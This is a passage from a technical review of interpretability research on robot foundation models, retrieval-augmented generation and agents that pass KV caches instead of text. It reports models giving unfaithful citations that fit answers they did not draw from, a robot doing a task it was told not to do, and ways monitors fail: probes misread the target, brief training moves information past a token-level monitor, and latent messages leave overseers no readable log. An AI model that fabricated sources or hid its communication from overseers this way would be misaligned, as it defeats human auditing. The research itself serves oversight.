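*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* tests whether a robot needs only the narrow band or uses it mostly because it learned to in training. The study removed connections from MolmoBot, training some versions from the underlying image-language model and adapting others from the released robot for 50,000 steps. The table gives success rates in per cent over 1,000 simulated episodes per task. In either placing task, an episode counts as a success if the object reached its goal at any moment.

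| Connections kept | Training | Pick | Pick and place | Place next to | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | released robot | 62.0 | 57.4 | 21.2 | 46.9 |
| Layers 23–25 | full | 57.7 | 59.2 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| Layer 24 | full | 63.0 | 53.0 | 20.8 | 45.6 |
| Layers 23–25 | adapted | 56.8 | 55.4 | 23.1 | 45.1 |
| Layer 24 | adapted | 54.7 | 54.0 | 24.9 | 44.5 |
| Layer 12 | adapted | 25.7 | 20.9 | 6.9 | 17.8 |

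The full and three-connection robots nearly tied on average, but their results differed by task. The three-connection version did 4.3 points worse at picking and about two points better at each placing task. The margin of error on these averages is 1.7 points, which reflects the number of test episodes but not how much results would vary if the experimenters repeated the training.

The layer-12 version shows that an arbitrary connection doesn't work, but it was a fairly weak control. If MolmoBot computes the target's location at about the same depth as MolmoAct2, layer 12 comes too early to contain it. A version restricted to layer 20 or layer 30 would have been a better test of how narrow the useful range of layers is.

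Removing the connections also made planning faster. The three-connection robot uses no output from the language model's last layers, so the model can skip them, and the time to plan one stretch of movement fell from 311 to 209 milliseconds.

On a physical robot, the experimenters compared two versions of π0.5 trained on the same data, one with all 18 connections and one restricted to layers 14 to 16. The full version succeeded in 64 of 100 trials and the restricted version in 67, but this is too few trials to rule out a real difference of ten points in either direction. The restricted version did worse at putting a marker in a mug (10 of 20 trials, versus 15) and better at putting a mug in a bin (8 of 10, versus 3). It also finished its successful trials about a quarter faster, which quicker computation can't explain. The experimenters suspect that the middle layers suffer less from overfitting.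 They did not test a physical robot restricted to a different band of layers.

### Whether other robots have the same band

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Layer Mystery of VLA*, compared more layers than MolmoBot, which used a single control layer. They froze the weights of three language models and, for each of two simulated benchmarks, trained a new action module on each layer in turn. They trained every combination three times. They also trained 54 designs that drew on several layers at once, and 47 did worse than the best single layer.

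That count is somewhat biased toward single layers, because the winning layer was the best of 28 or 36 candidates and part of its lead was luck. But the exceptions are not strong evidence for reading many layers. Five of the seven used the same design, and a further test showed that this design's advantage came from its different action module.

The best layer also varied by model and benchmark. With the language model Qwen3-VL-2B, it was layer 3 on one benchmark and layer 16 on the other. On the first benchmark, a second model did best at layer 15 of 28 and a third at layer 31 of 36. Always choosing the deepest layer lowered performance by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with choosing the best one. Because the language models were frozen, the best layers reflect where earlier training had left useful information. Training the whole robot together might move that information.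 An inspector would still have to find the functional boundary separately for each robot, and perhaps again after the robot learns new tasks.

Even within one robot, the most useful layers may change as it works. *LayerRoute* (2026) let the action module select among the language model's layers instead of reading them in a fixed arrangement. Average success rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points across four language models. The gains are small, but they are evidence against designing monitors as if the important signal always arrived at the same layer.

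### How the instruction reaches the arm

Each layer's vectors belong to particular tokens, so inspection requires knowing which tokens matter as well as which layer. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, blocked π0.5's action expert from attending to either the image positions or the text positions in its language model. They tested the robot on four sets of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks. Without the image positions, success fell from over 93% to 4% or less on every set. Without the text positions, success stayed above 96% on three sets and fell from 93.5% to 39.0% on the fourth, which consists of long tasks. The action expert relied on image positions mainly around a few layers, consistent with the narrow band found by patching.

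These results differ from the patches in MolmoAct2, where text positions held the target's location, because the models differ in which tokens can attend to which. In MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, the image tokens come before the instruction and cannot attend to it, so the model has to combine the two at text positions. In π0.5, attention runs both ways, so image positions can take in information from the instruction.

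*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* confirmed this with comparison B, in which only the request changes. Patching image positions had no effect in MolmoAct2 or MolmoBot but redirected π0.5. Likewise, when Shi and colleagues stopped π0.5's image and text tokens from attending to each other inside the language model, success on the long tasks fell to zero. An overseer who watched only the text positions in π0.5 would miss much of the instruction's influence.

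OpenVLA, the other main model in those tests, has no separate action expert. One network reads the picture and instruction and outputs movements as tokens. Blocking those tokens from attending to the text reduced success to zero on all four task sets, and the vulnerable layers were more spread out than in π0.5. The designed boundary in π0.5 may help concentrate the signal, but the two models differ in many other ways.

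In some robots, the instruction has little effect on which object the robot goes for. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scene fixed and asked for a different visible, reachable object. In simulation, four robot models still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in at most 13.0%. A physical robot running π0.5 chose the original object in 80.8% of trials and the requested one in 10.8%.

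The models still made some use of the instruction. Replacing it with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success on the same simulated tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%, and simple probes recovered the requested object from the models' internal vectors with high accuracy. A monitor built on such a probe would report the banana named in the instruction even when the arm reached for an apple.

Yet in the fruit experiments, changing the noun did redirect π0.5. The difference probably comes from training. Jiang and colleagues point out that many robot datasets repeatedly pair one scene with one target, so a model can learn to infer the task from the scene. Whether the instruction controls the target therefore depends on a robot's training as well as its architecture, and results from one version of π0.5 may not hold for another.

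*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports a similar weakness in π0.5. When told not to do a task, the model did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials. An empty instruction lowered its success rate from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where the scene allowed several goals, and from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the scene made the goal clearer.

The main experiment replaced signals inside the action expert at every moment of an episode. The researchers recorded these signals while π0.5 did one task, then inserted them while it faced a different scene and instruction. The arm followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. On a physical arm, signals from a block-stacking task overrode an instruction to put a soft toy in a bowl in all 26 trials, and the reverse swap worked in 18 of 26. Random signals of the same strength had this effect in only one of 48 trials.

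The experimenters then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air or whatever was there. The signals evidently specified a place in the workspace rather than an object to look for, which fits the idea that the expert works from a location.

According to Grant and colleagues, the language model chooses the goal and the action expert works out the coordinates. But the fruit experiments suggest that the language model works out the location and passes it to the expert. Finding coordinates deep inside the expert doesn't show that the expert computed them, since it may have received them.

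The roles of the language model and the expert may also differ between robot models. In SmolVLA, a smaller model, patches in the expert made the arm follow the recorded task about three times as often as patches in the language model. Patches in the expert tended to send the arm to the wrong place, while patches in the language model tended to make it stall.

### One token between picture and text

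Researchers can also test these questions without a robot, using image-language models. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compares models trained on images and text together from the start (Chameleon and Emu3) with models made by adding images to an existing language model (LLaVA, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U). In all of them, a special token marks where the image ends and the text begins. This token starts out the same for every image, so any information it comes to hold about a particular image must come from the image tokens during processing.

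The experimenters blocked the text from attending either to this end-of-image token or to the image tokens before it. The table gives scores for answering questions about pictures and writing captions, where higher is better.

| Model | Questions: nothing blocked | Marker blocked | Image tokens blocked | Captions: nothing blocked | Marker blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
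| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

Chameleon's captions became almost worthless without the marker, even though the text could still attend to every image token. A larger version's score fell from 0.47 to 0.01. The marker mattered less in Emu3, where blocking the image tokens harmed question answering more. It made almost no difference in LLaVA, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U.

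Other tokens in Chameleon served as controls. In the middle and later layers, the last image token received most of the text's attention to the image. Blocking it lowered the caption score only to 0.32, and blocking the 32nd token, which also received heavy attention, did not lower the score at all. An inspector who assumed that the boundary was at the token with the most attention would have picked the wrong token.

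Serra and colleagues then used the marker to change what the models reported. They chose ten pairs of animals, such as a flamingo and a great grey owl, and gave the model a picture of one followed by the words "This animal is a". They replaced the marker's vector with the one from a picture of the other animal. At the most effective layers, the second animal became the likelier answer in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. The same swap did nothing in LLaVA, where the information is spread over many image tokens. (Whether a person or a simple tool can read those tokens is a separate matter.)

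Chameleon's gate functions as a boundary, though an ordinary diagram of the model would show it only as a delimiter. LLaVA has a designed boundary, the connector between its image encoder and its language model, but no single token after the connector plays a similar role. Whether a model has a designed boundary therefore doesn't determine whether it has a narrow channel.

The gate is a single marker token, but it can hold a lot of information. Chameleon-7B's text can attend to it at each of the model's 32 layers, and with 4,096 numbers per layer, the token amounts to about 131,000 numbers. The text also attends to the image tokens and does worse without them, so inspecting the gate alone would miss some of the information passing from image to text. Concentrating so much information in one token also creates a security risk, and Serra and colleagues warn that tampering with it could change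 how the model describes a picture.

The gate can also be removed. The experimenters trained Chameleon and Emu3 for one pass over 15,000 examples with the end-of-image token hidden, so the models had to send information about the picture another way. Afterwards, blocking the token did little harm, and performance with everything visible was about the same as before. Ordinary training on the same examples left the gate in place. A monitor at this token could therefore miss information about the picture after a short round of training that users would hardly notice.

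Serra and colleagues suggest that the gate forms when a model learns images and text together from scratch, has to produce both, and starts from image tokens that capture local detail rather than whole objects. Janus and VILA-U also produce images but have no gate, so producing images isn't enough to form one. Chameleon and Emu3 share all three features, so it is impossible to tell from these models which matters most.

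### What patching can and cannot show

Patching tests whether changing a signal is enough to change behaviour, while ablation tests whether the system needs the signal, at least until further training gives it another route. The results can differ when two connections carry the same location and either is enough. Removing one then does no harm, while patching one may move the arm only part of the way to the new location. Shi and colleagues therefore present their blocking experiments as tests of necessity and leave sufficiency to patching.

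Both methods can put a network into states that don't occur in normal use. When the same team blocked attention between π0.5's image and text tokens, success on the long tasks fell to zero. When they also hid the text from the action expert, success rose to 71.5%. Text vectors computed without access to the image were apparently worse for the expert than no text at all, so the drop to zero overstates how much the robot needs attention between image and text. LLaVA's score of zero on questions about images is suspicious for a similar reason. Many of those questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that had only lost access to the image should get some right by guessing.

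Patching every layer and token is slow. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effect of each patch from gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust a network, instead of running the patch. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared these estimates with the effects of real patches inside the action experts of two robot models. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5. In π0.5, the estimates also had the wrong sign for instructions with reversed directions, such as "left" in place of "right". A map of important signals based only on gradients may therefore be nearly useless for one robot model even if the same method is accurate for another.

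The choice of measuring point also matters. In Wulff and Cangelosi's experiments, altered instructions affected π0.5's action expert mainly in its earliest layers and some later ones, which doesn't match the single band at layers 14 to 16. But they patched the expert's own signals, which mix new information from the language model with what the expert has already computed, while the fruit experiments changed only what the language model supplied. The scoring also differed. The fruit experiments were scored on the direction of the arm's path, whereas Wulff and Cangelosi scored how far the prediction strayed from a recorded demonstration of the original task. Their score shows that a word influences the movement, but not that the robot has understood the word.

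A patch can reveal only information that differs between the two runs. If both runs call for the same grip strength, swapping their signals leaves the grip unchanged, so the experiment can't show where the robot computes grip strength. The fruit experiments used 13 pairs of objects in two positions and patched only the first moment of each episode, when both objects were in view and the arm had not yet moved. The patches therefore can't show whether the same band carries the details of a grasp or a change of plan halfway through. The retrained robots completed whole tasks through a few connections, which suggests that the band carries enough information for the later stages too, but nobody has traced those stages by patching.

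A patch can succeed even if nobody understands the signal it swaps. Separate experiments would have to test whether an overseer could read such signals, and whether an alarm based on them would go off sooner or more reliably than one placed elsewhere.

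## Experiments that replace what a retriever or another agent hands over

The vectors that pass from a robot's language model to its action expert are unreadable, so researchers had to swap them between runs to learn what they carried. A retriever, by contrast, sends its generator text that anyone can read, and many systems print a citation beside each claim. The passages still may not show the basis of an answer, because the language model can also draw on facts learned in training. A model asked for the capital of Germany will answer "Berlin" whether or not the retriever finds a page about it.

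### Citations that fit an answer without producing it

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between correct and faithful citations. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped to cause the statement. If a model writes from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then attaches a retrieved page that supports this, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The answer looks exactly like one that the model took from the page.

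One experiment tested how Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents, chooses its citations. The researchers gave the model real users' questions with five Wikipedia excerpts each and collected the statements it supported with citations, which were typically two to four tokens long (for instance, "Emperor penguin"). They then added a statement to the end of a different document and asked the question again. A bare phrase is not evidence for an answer, so a citation to the altered document suggests that the model was matching words.

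When the new answer repeated the statement, Command R+ cited the doctored document 12% of the time if the document was chosen at random, 55% if the model had cited it for other claims, and 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it.

The paper's abstract overstates the result by presenting the highest figure as the share of citations that are unfaithful. That figure is the share of baits that worked in the most favourable condition, and the experiment didn't measure how often Command R+'s ordinary citations are unfaithful. Word-matching can't fully explain the result, because random documents would then have been cited as often as relevant ones. A passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" may have looked like weak support. A more direct test would change the relevant fact in a passage the model had actually cited and check whether the answer changed. Wallat and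 colleagues describe that condition but tested only the effect of irrelevant additions.

### Which passages the generator uses

In January 2026, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, measured how much each passage contributed to an answer. They held the answer fixed, removed passages from the prompt in many combinations, and recorded how the model's support for each token of the answer changed. A passage's contribution is its Shapley value, the average difference it makes when added to every possible selection of the others:

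$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here D is the set of k passages, and v(S) is the model's support for the original answer when it is given only the passages in S. Ten passages have 1,024 possible subsets, so the experimenters ran 100 and estimated the rest.

They tested two retrievers and three generators of 7 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Depending on the combination, the retriever's top passage was not among the three passages that most influenced the generator for 16.0% to 77.5% of questions. The most influential passage was outside the retriever's top three for 15.0% to 83.0% of questions. Ranking ten passages at random would leave the retriever's top passage out of the generator's top three 70% of the time, so in the worst combinations the two rankings matched no better than chance.

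The mismatch depends on both modules, not only the retriever. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities in Wikidata, keeping the same retriever but replacing the generator Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma 3 12B cut the share of neglected top passages from 77.5% to 40.5%. Mismatch is not always a fault, since a generator that skips an irrelevant passage is correcting the retriever. Still, agreement tended to accompany correct answers. On QAMPARI, whose questions each have several answers, a response that contained a correct answer was more than four times as likely to show high agreement as low agreement.

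Influence was also concentrated in a few high-scoring passages, while the rest clustered at a low level. An overseer could therefore read a few passages instead of ten, but the retriever's ranking is a poor guide to which ones.

Judging passages by topic works no better. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares measures of relevance, such as shared words, with a leave-one-out test that deletes one passage and records how much less likely the same answer becomes. The relevance measures picked out the used passages almost perfectly when the unused ones were about unrelated subjects, but did no better than guessing when the unused ones covered the same subject without containing the answer. The deletion test's accuracy barely changed between the two cases. A person skimming for relevance would probably also mistake unused passages on the same subject for used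 ones.

The deletion test misses redundancy, as does ablation inside a network. If two passages state the same fact, deleting either one changes little. The Shapley value reduces this problem because its average includes selections that already lack the other passage.

### Faults planted at a chosen search step

Some agents search several times before answering, so one bad passage can shape the next query. In *When Failures Propagate* (August 2026), Pothuru, Setty and Vidra planted a fault at a chosen search step and let the agent continue. In one set of runs, they changed a single fact in otherwise relevant evidence and left the document collection intact. One question, about the president of a new country, required the agent to find that Indonesia had set up a truth commission with East Timor. They changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" in the evidence from the second search. The agent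 continued, then replied that the president's name was not provided.

| Step with the altered fact | Runs | Correct answer | Altered fact in the answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311 | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 168 | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| 3 | 48 | 27% | 17% | 56% |

Most faults at the first two steps did no lasting harm, often perhaps because a later search could bring back the true fact. The agent had less opportunity to correct itself at the third step, but that can't be the full explanation, because in separate runs with cruder faults it still answered correctly 82% to 84% of the time, whichever step had the fault. Half of those cruder faults were empty or irrelevant results, which give an agent a more obvious reason to search again than a plausible wrong fact does. This is only a likely reason for the difference, since the two sets of runs used different search methods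 and partly different models. Pothuru and colleagues also didn't interrupt and resume any runs without inserting a fault, so some of the failures might have happened anyway.

The altered fact appeared in a later query in only 19 (6%) of the 301 runs that included a later query. A monitor that scanned the agent's queries for the false name would therefore have missed nearly all of the alterations. Reading the whole record helped somewhat. A language model given the record and the correct answer identified the altered step in 43% to 57% of failed runs.

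### How agents relay a cache

Agents that run on copies of the same language model can dispense with text between them. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) introduced LatentMAS, in which a planner, a critic, a refiner and a final agent work in turn. The planner reads the question and the instructions for its role, which fills its KV cache. It then takes a number of latent steps, in which it continues computing without choosing words. *SkillMem* (2026) writes one such step as

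$$z_{t+1} = \phi\bigl(h_t^{(L)}\bigr)$$

where h is the vector that the model's last layer produces at position t, and φ converts it into the form of an input. The model takes z as its next input, where it would normally take the next word. Each latent step adds another key and value to every layer of the cache.

The system then copies the planner's whole cache and places it in front of the critic's own, layer by layer. The critic reads its instructions, takes its own latent steps, and passes everything on to the refiner. In the notation of *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), agent i hands over

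$$\mathcal{M}_i = \mathcal{M}_{i-1} \oplus \mathcal{M}_{i,\text{prefill}} \oplus \mathcal{M}_{i,\text{reasoning}}$$

where ⊕ joins sequences end to end. The three parts are the cache that the agent inherited, the entries from the text it read, and the entries from its latent steps. Only the last agent in the chain writes any text.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* includes a theorem that a receiver given the sender's cache produces the same output as one given the sender's outputs directly. The theorem doesn't establish that the receiver's answer depends on what the sender passes to it.

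### What caches gain over text

A language model writes text one token at a time, and the next agent can't start until the message is complete. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack*, Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, took a median of 73.2 seconds to generate three text messages. They credit LatentMAS with average accuracy gains of 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points over text, and with finishing about four times as fast.

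Developers also hope to preserve detail that text leaves out. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of these systems, Liu (2026) observes that each token conveys at most about 17 bits, while the vector behind it has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. Choosing a token discards the probabilities the model assigned to the alternatives. But raw capacity exaggerates the advantage, because a message can contain many tokens. In LatentMAS, the senders also make no random choices, so their caches are fully determined by the text they read and the weights that all the agents share. By the data-processing inequality, a cache can't contain more information about the task than that text did, though it can save the receiver from processing the text again.

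The drawback of handing over a cache is its size. A cache for Qwen3-8B takes up 144 KiB per token, so a document of 10,000 tokens becomes a message of about 1.5 gigabytes. Rossi and colleagues had three agents read long Wikipedia articles for a fourth. Handing over the full caches would have left the fourth agent too little room to write an answer on any task.

In CacheBack, the receiver sends its question to the other agents. Each sender measures the attention from the question's tokens to each position in its own context, and sends only the highest-scoring positions. With Qwen3-8B, sending a quarter of the positions raised accuracy to 55.3%, from 40.7% with text messages, and cut the median time to finish answers to 50 simultaneous tasks from 612 to 192 seconds. Across four model families, the best settings raised accuracy by 7.3 to 20.7 points.

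Rossi and colleagues also replaced the question used to select positions with an unrelated one, about why "Le Chaton Fat" did not get a small-business loan. With one position in sixteen sent, accuracy fell from 46% to 23%. The content of the message clearly mattered, because the receiver had not seen the articles. But in many of the standard tests used to support LatentMAS, the final agent can read the whole question and could answer it alone.

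### Giving an agent the wrong cache

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (August 2026), Cheng, Das and Ramnath tested whether the content of a relayed cache explains such gains. They left the released systems unchanged and replaced the cache just before the receiver used it. The true cache is the one the sender computed for the question at hand. A mismatched cache is one the sender computed for a different question in the same batch. A zeroed cache has the right shape but contains only zeros, and a random cache contains noise with the same average and spread as the true one in each layer.

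The main measure, called the pairing effect, is the average accuracy that the receiver loses when it gets another question's cache:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\,p_i(C_i) - p_i(C_{\pi(i)})\,\bigr]$$

Here n is the number of questions, C_i is the cache for question i, and π assigns each question the cache of another. p_i(C) is the probability that the receiver answers question i correctly when given cache C. Both conditions use the same caches and differ only in which question gets which cache, so a positive effect can't come merely from receiving a well-formed cache.

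To check that the method could detect communication, Cheng and colleagues invented facts that only the sender saw. Each example has a registry of four lines such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", where the names and signal words are random seven-letter strings. The receiver sees a signal word and must choose which of four names keeps it. Its training can't help, so without the sender's information it must guess and should be right about 25% of the time.

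With the true cache from LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had read a registry that didn't contain the answer, the receiver scored 23.4% to 25.2%. With a mismatched cache it scored only about 11%, well below chance, because it used the wrong registry. 64% to 65% of its answers were correct for the other question's registry, so it was clearly using the cache. The pairing effect, the 89-point difference between the true and mismatched caches, combines the loss of the right information with the harm done by the wrong information. The difference of about 76 points between the true cache and the irrelevant registry is therefore a better estimate of what the message contributed.

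The result held for two other sizes of Qwen3 and for phi-4, a model from another family. Mistral-Nemo-12B reached 84% to 86% with the true cache. Rewriting the registry as a short prose paragraph did not change Qwen3-8B's perfect score.

These facts may have reached the receiver more through the cached text of the sender's prompt than through the sender's latent steps. LatentMAS has a setting that discards the prompt entries and passes on only the newest latent ones. Under that setting, accuracy fell to about 3.5% with either the true or the mismatched cache, but most of the receiver's answers also became unintelligible, so the test doesn't show where the facts were.

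### When the receiver can manage alone

Cheng and colleagues then ran the same replacements on GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) and MedQA (medical examination questions). They also ran the receiver without a cache from the sender. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over five runs of 500 questions.

| Receiver and benchmark | True | Mismatched | Zeroed | Random | No cache sent |
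|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 90.8 | 89.2 | 92.0 | 1.3 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 88.3 | 88.1 | 95.8 | 0.0 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 | 0.1 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 0.1 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 75.2 | 74.8 | 60.5 | 0.0 | 64.2 |

Receivers performed almost as well with a cache for the wrong question as with a cache for the right one. In seven combinations, including two with Qwen3-14B, a statistical test showed that the difference between the two was smaller than 2.8 points in either direction. Among these, Qwen3-4B on GSM8K showed a small real advantage of 1.5 points for the right cache. The results for Mistral-Nemo-12B were too variable to pass the test, but they showed no advantage for the right cache. Random caches destroyed performance in every case, so the receivers' output did depend on the cache.

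The 2.8-point margin comes from the average gain that LatentMAS reported in sequential chains, so it is loose for some individual benchmarks. On MedQA, LatentMAS reported a gain of only 0.3 points, and the plausible range for the pairing effect is −1.3 to +2.1 points, so the content of the right cache could still account for the whole gain. On GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, the range is within one point of zero, below the reported gain of 1.5 points.

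MedQA is also where removing the message was most misleading. Zeroing the cache cost 14.7 points, which looks like strong evidence that the sender's work helped the receiver. Supplying the wrong cache cost 0.4. The total splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{14.7}_{\text{true}-\text{zeroed}} = \underbrace{0.4}_{\text{true}-\text{mismatched}} + \underbrace{14.3}_{\text{mismatched}-\text{zeroed}}$$

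Damage from the zeros themselves accounts for 3.7 of the 14.3 points, since the receiver scored that much higher with no cache. The other 10.6 points were the benefit of having any normal cache. Much of this benefit seems to come from answer format. When the receiver had no cache, the scoring program could not read 554 of its 2,500 answers, compared with 34 when it had the true cache. Among the readable answers, 82% were correct without a cache and 76% with the true cache. The unreadable answers may have come from harder questions, so this difference doesn't prove that the cache did harm, but it gives no sign that the cache supplied medical knowledge.

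### A mismatched message as the control

Deleting a message removes its content, but it also removes any effect that receiving a normal message has on the receiver's behaviour, and it may leave the receiver with an input unlike any in its training. The size of the resulting change is therefore a poor measure of what the content contributed, and usually an overestimate. It was an underestimate for Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, where zeroing the cache raised accuracy by 7.5 points. Replacing the message with a mismatched one changes only its connection to the task. Activation patching in robots already does this by inserting a real signal from another scene.

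*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (July 2026), an audit of LatentMAS, reached a similar conclusion by replacing messages at the same boundary. It found that similar overall scores can hide opposing effects, and that the value of the messages' content varied considerably between models and tasks.

The control can exaggerate a message's effect, because the wrong message can mislead a receiver that has no other information, as the registry experiment showed. A small effect also applies only to the situation tested. When Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the registry as text too, it scored 100% even with a mismatched cache. Without the text, the same cache had determined most of its answers. A boundary that proves unimportant on a benchmark may therefore matter a great deal when one agent holds information that the others lack.

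*See What I See, Know What I Think* passed caches between two copies of Qwen3-4B and zeroed most of their 288 groups of keys and values. A receiver that could also read the question scored 88.3% on GSM8K with only 10 groups intact, against 91.7% with all of them. A receiver that couldn't read the question still did badly with 150 groups intact. How far engineers can compress the message depends on how much information the receiver already has.

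### The same test on other channels

Cheng and colleagues applied the registry test to two other released systems, with Qwen3-8B as the receiver both times. KVComm sends the cache from only some layers, 11 of 36 in this test. C2C uses a trained network to translate one model's cache for a different model, and in this test the cache came from Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

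| System | True | Mismatched | Irrelevant registry | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100.0 | 11.1 | 24.3 | 1.8 |
| KVComm | 31.6 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| C2C | 23.0 | 22.7 | 21.3 | 6.0 |

An engineer who tested C2C only by zeroing its message would see accuracy drop from 23% to 6% and might conclude that the channel worked. But the test with a mismatched cache found no sign that information about the registry got through. C2C's designers trained it on models that both process the same input, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* notes, so it may never have had to carry facts that the receiver lacked. Cheng and colleagues tested only one released version and do not dispute C2C's published benchmark results.

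KVComm carried some of the registry, but its effect was about a tenth of LatentMAS's. The robots, by contrast, worked well with three of 36 connections, but they had trained with the narrow channel and needed little more than a location. Qwen3-8B had to recover arbitrary strings through layers it had not been trained to rely on. CacheBack lost far less by dropping positions and having the receiver recompute every layer for the rest, so a cache can be compressible across positions but not across layers.

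### What overseers lose when text disappears

Text messages between agents also serve as a log. Liu names debugging, alignment auditing and safety review among the tasks that depend on messages people can read. In LatentMAS, agents write no text before the final answer. An overseer can still record everything the agents read, and could rerun the senders to reproduce their caches, but no one can read what an intermediate agent concluded. If the critic wrongly approves a bad plan, the log will contain the question and the bad answer, but no record of the approval.

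How serious this is depends partly on whether the written messages ever guided the receiver, and the citation experiment gives reason not to assume they did. The assumption is easier to check with text, because experimenters can change one name in a passage and follow the consequences, as Pothuru and colleagues did. With a cache, experimenters can swap the whole message or large blocks of it, but they don't know which numbers to alter to change a single fact.

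Text also limits how much information one agent can pass to another. At 17 bits per token, a 200-token message contains at most 3,400 bits, while a full cache gives the receiver access to the sender's entire context. Rossi and colleagues warn that a latent message does not guarantee confidentiality, because the sender computes it from private material.

Developers who favour caches reply that most messages between agents are intermediate working that users don't need to see. Liu recommends caches for closely linked agents that share a model and have to respond quickly, and text where people must supervise the exchange or different organisations work together. But an overseer rarely knows in advance which intermediate step will go wrong. LatentMAS has a debugging mode that generates text alongside the caches, but that text could be unfaithful, just as a citation can be, and would need the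 same kind of test.

CacheBack could keep part of the record readable. The positions it selects from a sender's documents correspond to actual tokens, so the sender can transmit their vocabulary numbers instead of vectors, which made the messages about 75 times smaller. An overseer could print those tokens to see which parts of the documents the sender had passed on. Rossi and colleagues sent vectors in their reported experiments because the difference in transfer time was negligible on their hardware. The latent steps would remain unreadable either way, since they don't correspond to words.

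## Studies that read boundary signals without changing them

Like an agent's latent steps, the vectors a connector passes to a language model don't correspond to words, but a simple tool may be able to translate them. Researchers have tried several tools, and their conclusions about whether connector outputs are readable have changed since 2023.

### Ways to read a vector

A language model stores one input vector for every token in its vocabulary. The simplest way to read an unknown vector h is to look for the tokens whose input vectors e point in the most similar direction, as measured by cosine similarity:

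$$\cos(h, e_i) = \frac{h \cdot e_i}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert e_i \rVert}$$

The logit lens multiplies a vector from an earlier layer of a language model by the model's output matrix, which normally turns the last layer's vector into a score for each possible next token. It works best near the end of the network, and it may return a likely next word instead of a description. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) applied it to part of a picture that showed the written word "couch" and got continuations such as "potato".

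Both tools compare the vector with isolated tokens, but after a few layers a language model's vector for a word also depends on the surrounding sentence. Krojer and colleagues therefore ran about three million short picture descriptions through each language model and stored the word vectors at eight depths. To interpret an image token (one of the vectors that the connector supplies), they find the stored vectors closest to it. For a patch of a church tower, the matches included "clocks" from a phrase about a large tower with clocks.

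A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers must decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a signal from a few active features. An encoder E turns a signal x, made of d numbers, into m feature strengths z, where m is usually larger than d and most strengths are zero. A matrix D then turns the features back into an approximation of the signal. Training minimises

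$$\lVert x - D\,E(x) \rVert^2$$

while allowing, for example, only the k largest features to be non-zero. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The name is a guess, since training rewards features for rebuilding the signal and not for matching human concepts.

### The 2023 finding on connectors

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied a model in which a single linear layer connected an image encoder trained only on pictures to a language model trained only on text. For 1,000 photographs, they found the five vocabulary tokens nearest to each output of this layer and scored how well they matched the photograph. The average score was 19.17, compared with 19.22 for random vectors and 27.89 for nouns from human descriptions.

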